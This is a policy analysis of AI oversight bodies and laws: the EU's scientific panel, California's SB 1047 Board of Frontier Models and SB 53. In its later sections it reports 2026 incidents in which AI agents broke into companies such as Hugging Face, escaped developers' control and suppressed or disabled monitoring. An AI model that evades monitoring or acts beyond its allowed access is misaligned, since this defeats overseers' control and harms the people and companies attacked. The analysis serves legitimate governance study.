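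The Commission has done part of this. It sent formal requests in its first month with the new powers, then asked two leading developers more specific questions. But according to the open letter, the regime's credibility also depends on penalties in suitable cases. The Commission's account of 25 November mentions only requests for information, not model evaluations or fines. Touzet's six months end in early February 2027, so it is too soon to say the Commission has failed her test.

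Touzet was discussing the Commission's powers and did not call for an alert. Her argument could still support one, because the AI Office would find it harder to put off acting on the case if a majority of the panel had formally warned it. An alert would do less to answer the complaint about Europe's silence, since the public might never see the alert.

Virkkunen has taken the incidents seriously in public. In August, she told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU considered loss of human control one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). In October, she said that companies were not investing enough time and resources in testing their models. Because she already held these views, the panel had less need to issue an alert. Advice without an alert would be much weaker under a commissioner who wanted to leave the companies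 alone.

The published accounts of the panel's meetings do not record whether any member wanted an alert, but some members' earlier work gives a rough idea of their interests. In 2025, the year before she joined the panel, Charlotte Stix and her colleagues argued that governments should use tools they already had to prepare for loss of control. Walter Quattrociocchi told Key4biz when the panel was appointed that the important question was under what conditions people could safely delegate a task to an AI system. Neither view clearly favours an alert, but Quattrociocchi's question seems better suited to patient advisory work.

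The Commission also gets advice from outside the panel. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had quietly hired outside specialists to help it spot signs that models might evade human oversight. They included METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. The AI Office might have thought of much the same questions with METR's help, but only the panel can issue a qualified alert. If it only ever gives advice, it will be doing work the Commission can buy elsewhere and leaving that power unused.

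It was reasonable for the panel to ask for the facts first rather than send an alert in October, especially when the Commission did not know how many incidents there had been. The law allows the panel to give both advice and alerts, so members who have suggested questions can still vote for an alert later. The case for an alert would be stronger if the companies' answers showed that a model on sale in Europe was still dangerous and the AI Office did nothing.

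For that to work, members need to know what the companies said. The panel could ask the AI Office to share the answers, and if the Office refused, 20 members could authorise a request for assistance. That procedure appears to be designed for new questions to a developer, so it may not cover answers the Commission already has. The panel would have been better placed if it had agreed with the AI Office, before contributing its questions, that a few members would read the answers.

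## SB 1047 and the Board of Frontier Models

Unlike the EU's scientific panel, California's Board of Frontier Models would have had power over general rules. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses, the Board could have blocked a state agency's rules. It would have had no formal part in deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release.

### The nine seats

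The Board would have had nine members from 1 January 2026:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| One member of the open-source community, which publishes software for anyone to use and change | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One member of the AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
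| One expert in AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Two academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Two members with no stated qualification | Senate Rules Committee |

The bill contains no voting rule for the Board. California's Civil Code generally lets a majority exercise a power that a law gives jointly to three or more public officers, so five of the nine members could probably have approved rules. The governor would have chosen five members, and he also appoints the head of the Government Operations Agency, which would have written the rules. If his five appointees had voted together, they could have approved his own administration's rules without any of the legislature's four appointees. The main check on this was the Senate's power to reject his nominees.

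Members would have served "at the pleasure of" whoever appointed them, for at most eight consecutive years. A governor could therefore have dismissed an appointee over a vote. The bill also required members to be free of outside influence and to take instructions from no one, but following that rule would not have protected them from dismissal. The EU panel's members are somewhat safer, because the Commission needs a ground for dismissing them.

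The bill also barred members from having a financial interest, when appointed or later, in "an entity that is subject to regulation by the board". This wording is awkward because the Board would have approved another agency's rules and regulated nobody itself. It presumably referred to developers of the models the bill covered, and perhaps also to their auditors and the operators of large computing clusters, who would also have had duties under the bill.

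This bar would have limited who could fill the industry seat. An employee of OpenAI or Google has an obvious financial interest in the company, so the governor would have had to appoint someone else, perhaps someone from a start-up that builds products on another company's model, or a former employee who had sold their shares. Such a start-up still depends on the big developers' prices and products, and it is unclear whether the bar would have covered that dependence. The EU avoided the problem by putting industry representatives on a separate body.

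### The power to approve rules

The Government Operations Agency would have had to issue three things by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards:

- regulations updating how much training computation brought a model within the law
- regulations with binding requirements for audits
- guidance on preventing unreasonable risks of "critical harm".

None of these could take effect without the Board's approval. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from criminal conduct by a model with little human supervision, as well as other harms of comparable severity.

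The Board could not have drafted or amended a rule, but because it could refuse one, its members could probably have influenced the text by telling the Agency which version they would accept. The bill set no deadline for the Board's decision and did not require it to give reasons, so the Board could also have blocked a rule by never voting on it.

The Board had power over only one of the two thresholds that defined a "covered model". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. Both conditions still applied after that date, but the Agency and the Board could then change the number of operations. Only the legislature could change the cost condition, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed in its analysis of the bill.

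If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25 would have covered no new models, because training at that scale would have cost only $50 million. Raising it to 10^27 would have exempted models trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 operations. At these prices, the Board's vote on thresholds would have mattered only when the Agency wanted to cover fewer models. If computing had become cheaper, as it usually does, even a model trained with 10^26 operations would have fallen outside the law, and the Board could not have prevented that.

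The guidance was also fairly weak, since developers only had to "consider" it. The audit regulations would have bound auditors, who had to check every covered developer once a year. These regulations may have been the most useful thing the Board could vote on, because a strict rule about how auditors test a company's claims would have affected every covered developer.

### If the Board refused

If the Agency had not adopted a regulation updating the thresholds before 1 January 2027, the bill's original definition of a covered model would have stayed in force until it did. The same rule would have applied to models made by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on additional data). The original definition covered these if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

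A refusal by the Board would therefore have left developers with duties in every case:

| What the Board refuses | What applies in the meantime |
|---|---|
| The first new thresholds | The original thresholds |
| Later thresholds | Probably the last ones that the Board approved |
| Audit regulations | Yearly audits that follow auditors' best practices |
| Guidance | The duties in the bill itself, along with any federal guidance |

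The provision in the first row has a small gap. The original definition continued only if the Agency did "not adopt" a regulation, but another clause described regulations as "adopted" by the Agency before the Board had approved them. If the Agency had adopted a threshold in December 2026 and the Board had rejected it in January, a developer could have argued that no threshold applied, because the original had lapsed once the Agency had adopted a regulation and the new one had never taken effect. A court would probably have rejected this argument, because the bill told courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, and leaving every model uncovered would have defeated them. The legislature could have prevented the argument by writing "if no regulation has taken effect".

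A deadlock between the Agency and the Board would have favored whichever side preferred the existing rules. A safety expert with four allies on the Board could have stopped the Agency from raising the threshold, but even a unanimous Board could not have lowered it without the Agency. The bill had no procedure for breaking a deadlock. The Agency could have tried a new draft, the legislature could have changed the law, or the governor could have replaced his appointees, which would have been quickest.

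### Who decided whether a model was safe

An objection to a particular model would have gone through the developer, an auditor, the Attorney General and a court. The Board could not issue an alert about a model, order tests or stop a release. The bill did not give the Board a right to see developers' confidential safety documents.

The developer was the first to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. Before training a covered model, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for and manage the risk of critical harm. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause such harm and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not release the model if there was "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but it judged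 this itself and needed nobody's permission. It had to send its first statement of compliance to the Attorney General no more than 30 days after the release.

SB 1047's ban would also have applied to use inside the company, except to train or evaluate the model or to comply with the law. It would probably have covered a developer that used an unreleased model to help build its next one, whereas it is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers this kind of use.

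The bill would also have required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer was complying with its duties, listed any failures and recommended improvements. One duty was to take reasonable care against critical harm, so an auditor could have written that a developer's precautions were too weak. But the auditor could not have stopped a release, and the developer would not have had to adopt the recommendations. The developer would have had to publish the report with sensitive passages removed and give the Attorney General the full version on request. It would also have chosen and presumably paid the auditor, giving the auditor some reason to be lenient. The bill tried to counter this with penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important or recklessly broke the audit rules.

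SB 1047 would have allowed but not required the Attorney General to sue over any violation. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, and their employees could have reported dangers there without fear of retaliation. A Board member who thought a released model was dangerous could have written to the Attorney General, but would have had little more power than any other Californian who did so.

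Finally, a court would have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care. It would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how it compared with those of similar developers, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how well the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been decisive. The court could then have issued an injunction, such as an order to keep a model off the market.

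Fines were harder to get because a court could fine a developer for breaking its safety duties only if the violation had caused harm or theft, or was an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million, far below what the EU can demand from a large company. An injunction was therefore the stronger remedy, particularly before any harm had happened.

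### From a Frontier Model Division to a Board

A late change to the bill distanced experts from particular models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology to review developers' yearly reports, among other duties. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to Bustamante.

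In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed moving the Division to the Government Operations Agency, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. It also proposed letting the Division update the thresholds. The committee noted that the most advanced models of the time were trained with about a tenth of the 10^26 operations set as the threshold. Better training data might one day make models trained with that amount of computation dangerous. Models at 10^26 might also turn out to be harmless, and checking them all would then waste the Division's time.

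The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have put the Division under the Board's direct supervision. The Division would have held developers' safety protocols and incident reports, and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. This is the closest SB 1047 came to the EU's qualified alert. If the Board thought a company was breaking the law, it could have directed its staff to tell the Attorney General, and the staff would have had the company's documents to support the case.

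In a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) proposed that the legislature delete the section creating the Division. The same section created the Board, so on a literal reading the proposal would have removed both. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to prescribe methods, and that officials might be wrong about what prevented a catastrophe. It said that the Division would have a vague mandate and no firsthand experience of building frontier models, and might follow a political agenda. Anthropic preferred to let companies write their own safety plans and to hold them liable if a bad plan contributed to a disaster. It also proposed giving the Government Operations Agency the power to raise the threshold.

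Wiener accepted part of this. On 15 August, he amended the bill to abolish the Division but keep the Board and enlarge it from five members to nine. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, attributed the change to stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Nathan Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill. He wrote that the Division's three most important tasks had gone to the Government Operations Agency, and that the Board remained to oversee the Agency's work on them. Several of the Division's other tasks went to the Attorney General or disappeared:

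| Task | Text of 3 July | Text passed in August |
|---|---|---|
| Write the thresholds | Division, under the Board's supervision | Agency, with the Board's approval |
| Set standards for audits | Division, as guidance | Agency, as binding regulations with the Board's approval |
| Receive compliance statements and incident reports | Division | Attorney General |
| Advise the Attorney General on possible violations | Division | Nobody named |
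| Set up a committee to advise the governor on AI emergencies | Division | Nobody named |

The July version of the bill already had both a Board and a Division, and the Board did not inherit the Division's staff or files. An opponent of the bill, who called the change a deception in the newsletter From the New World, was therefore wrong to claim that Wiener had only renamed the Division as the Board. The critic was partly right, because the state would still have written the same kinds of rules. But the experts had lost their main source of information about individual companies and the staff who could have used it.

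The change also did little to address Anthropic's complaint about inexperience. The Government Operations Agency handles things like state purchasing, personnel and computer systems, so its officials were even less likely than those of a specialised division to know how a frontier model works. The larger Board, with new seats for experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, was probably meant to make up for this. But the Board would have seen only finished drafts, which is a poor substitute for having knowledgeable people write them, though members could have helped informally.

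Anthropic (2024) nevertheless told Newsom in a letter on 21 August that the new version was "halfway between" its own proposal and the original bill, and that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. Anthropic did not mention the Board, but it still worried that the Agency could bind auditors, who would then measure companies against a standard as vague as reasonable care. It also disliked the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction before any harm had occurred.

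That second worry had some basis in the text. The July version let a court order a model shut down or even deleted, but only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent. The August version dropped both the list of drastic orders and the express limit on when a court could issue them. Calvin answered that California law already reserves injunctions for acts that threaten irreparable injury, so such orders would still have been hard to obtain.

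In a letter to the Assembly's Speaker on 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged improvements to the bill but still saw substantial problems with its basic construction. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day by 30 votes to 9.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that such a law could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that any framework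 had to be based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading and keep pace with the technology.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he said that a California-only law might be justified if it was based on science.

Newsom's veto message contains no complaint about the Board's members, cost or powers, though he may have had objections that he didn't write down. The message mentions the Board only once, in a description of the bill, as a state entity that would "oversee the development of these models". This overstates the Board's role, since it would have overseen rules and not the development of any model.

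Two of his reasons, however, do bear on the Board's work. He wanted a law that could adapt, and SB 1047 required the Agency to revise the thresholds every year in line with technological developments and scientific literature, subject to the Board's approval. The message does not discuss this procedure, which weakens his argument. His point about small models was stronger, because the $100 million condition meant that neither the Agency nor the Board could have extended the law to a cheap model, however dangerous it was.

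The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which supported the bill, responded the same day in a joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). In it, Wiener said the veto left the most powerful AI companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that voluntary commitments rarely worked out well for the public. He called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. He also accused Newsom of contradicting himself by saying the bill went both too far and not far enough, and regretted that the governor's office had not raised its concerns while there was time to amend the text. Calvin called the veto a gamble with public safety, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed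 the tech industry's money.

A law can be too strict with a large model that summarises emails and also too lax with a small one that designs viruses, so the charge of contradiction is not quite fair. The researchers' involvement shows that the bill's drafters took expert advice, but not that training cost is a good measure of danger.

A stronger reply is that the bill's duties began before training, when there was no model to test and nobody could know for certain how people would use it. Expected size and cost were among the few things a developer could know by then. Newsom's preferred test, how people use a system, would also have missed some of the dangers the bill addressed. If thieves copy a model's weights, it makes little difference whether the developer meant it for hospitals or for advertising. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a paragraph-by-paragraph response, the blogger TheZvi also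 made the fair point that the bill mostly asked companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

Nobody quoted in the press release mentioned the Board. The supporters were answering Newsom's objections, and he had raised none about the Board.

The legislature did not override the veto, which would have required two-thirds of the members of each house. The Senate's 30 votes for the bill would have been enough, but Bustamante gives the Assembly's count as 48, and an override there needed 54. The veto message did not require Wiener to leave a board of experts out of the new bill he introduced the following year.

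## SB 53 and oversight without an expert panel

Under California's SB 53, the developer judges whether its own frontier model is safe enough to release. No state official has to answer a warning from an outside expert.

### The Working Group and the missing board

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to advise on what the state should do instead. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, its leaders were computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, UC Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Li had prominently opposed SB 1047. The group examined the bill's weak points and took comments from more than 60 experts.

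The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would keep control of their safety practices but disclose much more about them, and public bodies would check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning. If legislators act too early, they may lock in bad policies, and if they wait, people may come to serious harm. A law that makes companies disclose evidence gives legislators more information for later decisions.

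State Senator Scott Wiener said that a draft of the group's report might influence SB 53, LAist reported. The law follows the group's advice, which Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* summarises, more closely on disclosure than on outside checks:

| Working Group's advice | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Companies publish their safety practices and test results | Requires this of large developers, partly in summary form |
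| Developers report incidents to the government | Requires reports of four kinds of incident |
| Whistleblowers get legal protection | Protects some employees |
| Outsiders evaluate advanced models | Makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they need not use any |
| Thresholds reflect capabilities, number of users and risk | Uses computation and revenue |
| Independent researchers can test models without legal threats | Adds no protection |

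SB 53 praises the Working Group's principles but doesn't explain why it has no equivalent of the Board of Frontier Models. The most likely reason is that a board would have had little to vote on. Under SB 53, only the legislature can change the computation threshold, and no agency writes the kind of audit rules or safety guidance that SB 1047's Board would have approved. The Working Group said that an incident reporting system "does not necessarily require AI-specific regulatory authority or tools", which is consistent with having existing offices administer SB 53.

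Politics probably mattered too. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise after the veto, and Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the bill. A California Legislature analysis lists Economic Security California Action and Encode (formerly Encode Justice) among SB 53's sponsors. Both had also sponsored SB 1047, so they were evidently willing to accept a bill without a board.

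These reasons explain why California has no board that votes on rules, but they don't really explain why it has no advisory panel. The EU's panel doesn't approve rules either, and Cal OES, an emergency agency, may now have to interpret a report that an AI model deceived its developer.

Cal OES can hire people who understand such reports. Michael Chen, one of Ziosi's co-authors, now works there, while Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic. But an employee would find it much harder than a panel member to disagree publicly with the agency.

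SB 53 does provide for one body that includes AI experts, a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The consortium has no role in judging models, depends on separate funding and dissolves once it delivers its plan.

### The developer's framework and its decision to release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The model doesn't have to be on the market, so SB 53 avoids the EU's difficulty with models used only internally.

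The law is mainly about "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
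- escape from the control of the developer or user.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from internal use.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for these frameworks. A company that promises an outside test before every release has to carry it out, but a company that writes that it generally prefers to test models itself seems to satisfy the law just as well. The state can therefore hold a careful company to more promises than it can a careless one.

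The developer can also change its framework without an official's approval. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it, so a company about to break a promise could weaken the promise first and tell the public afterwards. Having to justify the change in public should discourage this.

The developer alone decides whether to release a model. Its framework must describe how it reviews the risks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, but SB 53 does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, whereas SB 1047 would have. The developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases the model, and may redact it to protect trade secrets or security. A large developer's report must also summarise its risk assessments and their results. Outside experts might therefore first see that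 summary on the day the model is released.

The rule against misleading statements is probably more useful to critics. It bars a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The Attorney General would have a fairly clear case against a company that called a model safe when its own tests showed serious danger, but might have none if the company had honestly misread the tests.

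### Reports to Cal OES

A large developer must send Cal OES summaries of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must do this every three months unless it chooses another reasonable schedule. Cal OES must restrict access to staff who need the information. The law does not require it to evaluate the summaries or reply to them.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law's wording leaves some doubt about whether a developer that has warned the police must also report to Cal OES within 15 days, so it would be wise to do both.

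Members of the public can also report incidents, and this is the only route SB 53 gives outside experts. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. An expert who has tested a model has the same standing as any other member of the public. The report must also concern an incident, so the form doesn't suit a warning about what a model might do in the future.

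Cal OES can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 doesn't let it question the developer, test the model or order any change.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 also protects some employees who raise concerns with the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

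This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

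A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel for these employees and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done. This is the only place where SB 53 entitles the person raising a concern to a reply:

| Who raises the concern | With whom | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, about an incident | Cal OES | Review the report |
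| Large developer, about internal use | Cal OES | Keep the summary secure |
| Outside expert or other member of the public | Cal OES | Nothing, though it may review the report |
| Protected employee | Attorney General | Count the report in a yearly summary, if he has reviewed it |
| Protected employee | Large developer, through the internal channel | Send monthly updates |

### Penalties and yearly reports

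Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. A large developer may have to pay if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not mention them, so they face no penalty under that section if they fail to report.

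The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and the court sets the amount based on the violation's severity. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour. The EU's maximum for a company of that size would be about 600 times higher. Penalties for several violations could add up, but SB 53 does not penalize a developer for releasing a dangerous model if the developer followed its own framework and told the truth.

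From 1 January 2027, three offices must report each year. Cal OES gives the legislature and the governor anonymised totals about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General does the same for reports from protected employees. The Department of Technology considers views from academics, industry and others, then advises the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, though the legislature doesn't have to respond.

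The Department's list does not include the definition of a critical safety incident. The Department could presumably comment on that definition anyway, but its task under SB 53 is only to advise on which companies and models the law should cover.

### The incident definitions and the events of 2026

Most people would call the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models serious safety incidents, but SB 53 has four narrow categories, and three of them require actual harm:

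| Kind of critical safety incident | Does it fit the 2026 events? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably not, because of the scale required |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
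| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under certain conditions | Possibly |

The second kind comes close to covering an AI agent that attacks a company without human oversight, because the definition of catastrophic risk lists such attacks. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, and the word "materialization" suggests that harm on this scale must have happened. Lost data could count as property damage because the law includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share price would not.

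The gap is clearest for loss of control. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's account in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI did not have to report any of these cases as a loss of control unless it hurt somebody.

CalMatters describes the reporting duty as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. This description omits deception, the one kind of reportable incident that requires no harm. Deception is reportable only if the model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It must also have done so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

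The best public candidate involves agents that OpenAI was using internally. The company reported in early October that they had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. Suppressing an alert also seems deceptive, though an agent that openly switched off a monitor might not have deceived anyone.

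The last condition is harder to judge. OpenAI could say that the agents were only trying to finish routine tasks and that nobody came closer to a catastrophe. A critic could answer that the company's models had already broken into another business, so their ability to hide what they were doing made a serious attack more likely. SB 53 does not define "materially increased" or set a baseline for comparing the risk. An expert panel would have been a natural place to send the question, but the developer makes the first judgement, and if it decides not to report, Cal OES may never learn that there was a question.

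The Hugging Face attack happened during a test of hacking ability. A test designed to make a model hack isn't necessarily designed to make it deceive its developer, so the exception might not cover deception during that test. But escaping from a test environment isn't always deception.

Another weakness of the 15-day limit is that it starts only when the developer discovers an incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The law doesn't expressly require a developer to monitor models during training or testing, so a company that watches its agents less closely may have less to report.

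OpenAI now says the law should require such monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to look for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This would describe the Hugging Face attack much better than the present definitions do, and it would apply even if nobody had been hurt.

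### Reports by developers and the lawsuit against OpenAI

The public does not know whether any developer has filed an incident report under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first yearly totals, which will be anonymised, are not due until 2027. If the total is zero, readers won't be able to tell whether there were no reportable incidents or developers failed to report them.

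Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted mainly under older laws. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* calls this the first lawsuit by a state over the attacks.

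The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because a business practice that breaks another statute can also break the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

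Under the older laws, Bonta has asked the court to order changes to how OpenAI operates and to make it give up profits from the practices he objects to. SB 53's penalty section provides for neither remedy. Either could matter much more to a company of OpenAI's size than a $1 million penalty. The case therefore lends some support to the Working Group's view that the state doesn't always need special powers over AI.

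The case is less encouraging about disclosure. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If Cal OES had received detailed reports about the incidents, Bonta could presumably have obtained them. The complaint is only weak evidence that OpenAI filed none, since Bonta has a reason to stress what the company withheld. But SB 53 was meant to give the state early information about AI risks, and it does not seem to have given Bonta what he needed.

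Bonta decided to sue OpenAI. He did not need approval from an expert body, and no such body could have required him to sue. A judge will decide whether OpenAI must change anything. If Bonta had declined to sue, a scientist who thought OpenAI's tests were dangerous would have had no right under SB 53 to make him reconsider.

### Verifiers and auditors

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws governing outside experts who review particular AI models and systems. SB 813 creates a state scheme for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess models and systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

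Developers do not have to use a verification organisation. *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, describes these organisations as reviewing models and recommending ways to address the risks they find. The developer decides whether to follow a recommendation, and a developer that expects an unwelcome one can choose not to hire a verifier. AB 1405 regulates the auditors, which may make their findings more trustworthy, but it doesn't require developers to act on them.

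The order also sped up the timetable. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria and procedures for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete a second set of requirements, apparently those for the auditor register, by 1 December 2027. California is therefore unlikely to have certified verifiers before the middle of 2027.

Unlike California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 requires the developers it covers to undergo outside audits from 2028. The two states' laws are otherwise broadly similar. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York as all concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

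### The governor's expert group

Executive Order N-9-26 also told the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts on strengthening California's AI safety laws. The Agency had until 16 November to send its recommendations to the governor. The experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford University.

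CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* credits the four with drawing up the recommendations, but the order made the Agency responsible for them. The Agency had to consult experts but could reject their advice. The order did not require the governor to reply to the recommendations, and it created no rights enforceable in court. Unlike the EU's panel, the group had no continuing role after November.

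The order asked about four possible changes:

- making large frontier developers host verification organisations in their labs
- requiring independent checks of the documents that developers must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- adding loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones, to the reporting rules.

The last item suggests that Newsom's office also doubted whether SB 53 covered the events of 2026. Ziosi took a similar view, calling the law a critical first step but arguing that California needed better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents.

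The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes much further than SB 53. It proposes that the state set minimum safety standards and license verification organisations to test whether developers meet them. The verifiers would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Outside experts would therefore report directly to the state, but this requirement alone wouldn't oblige regulators to act on the findings.

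Developers would also have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state could limit the use of AI to design more capable AI.

The strongest proposal would let state officials order a model's immediate shutdown. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer would have to comply at once but could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it when the danger passed. A verifier's findings could supply the evidence, but officials would decide whether to use them.

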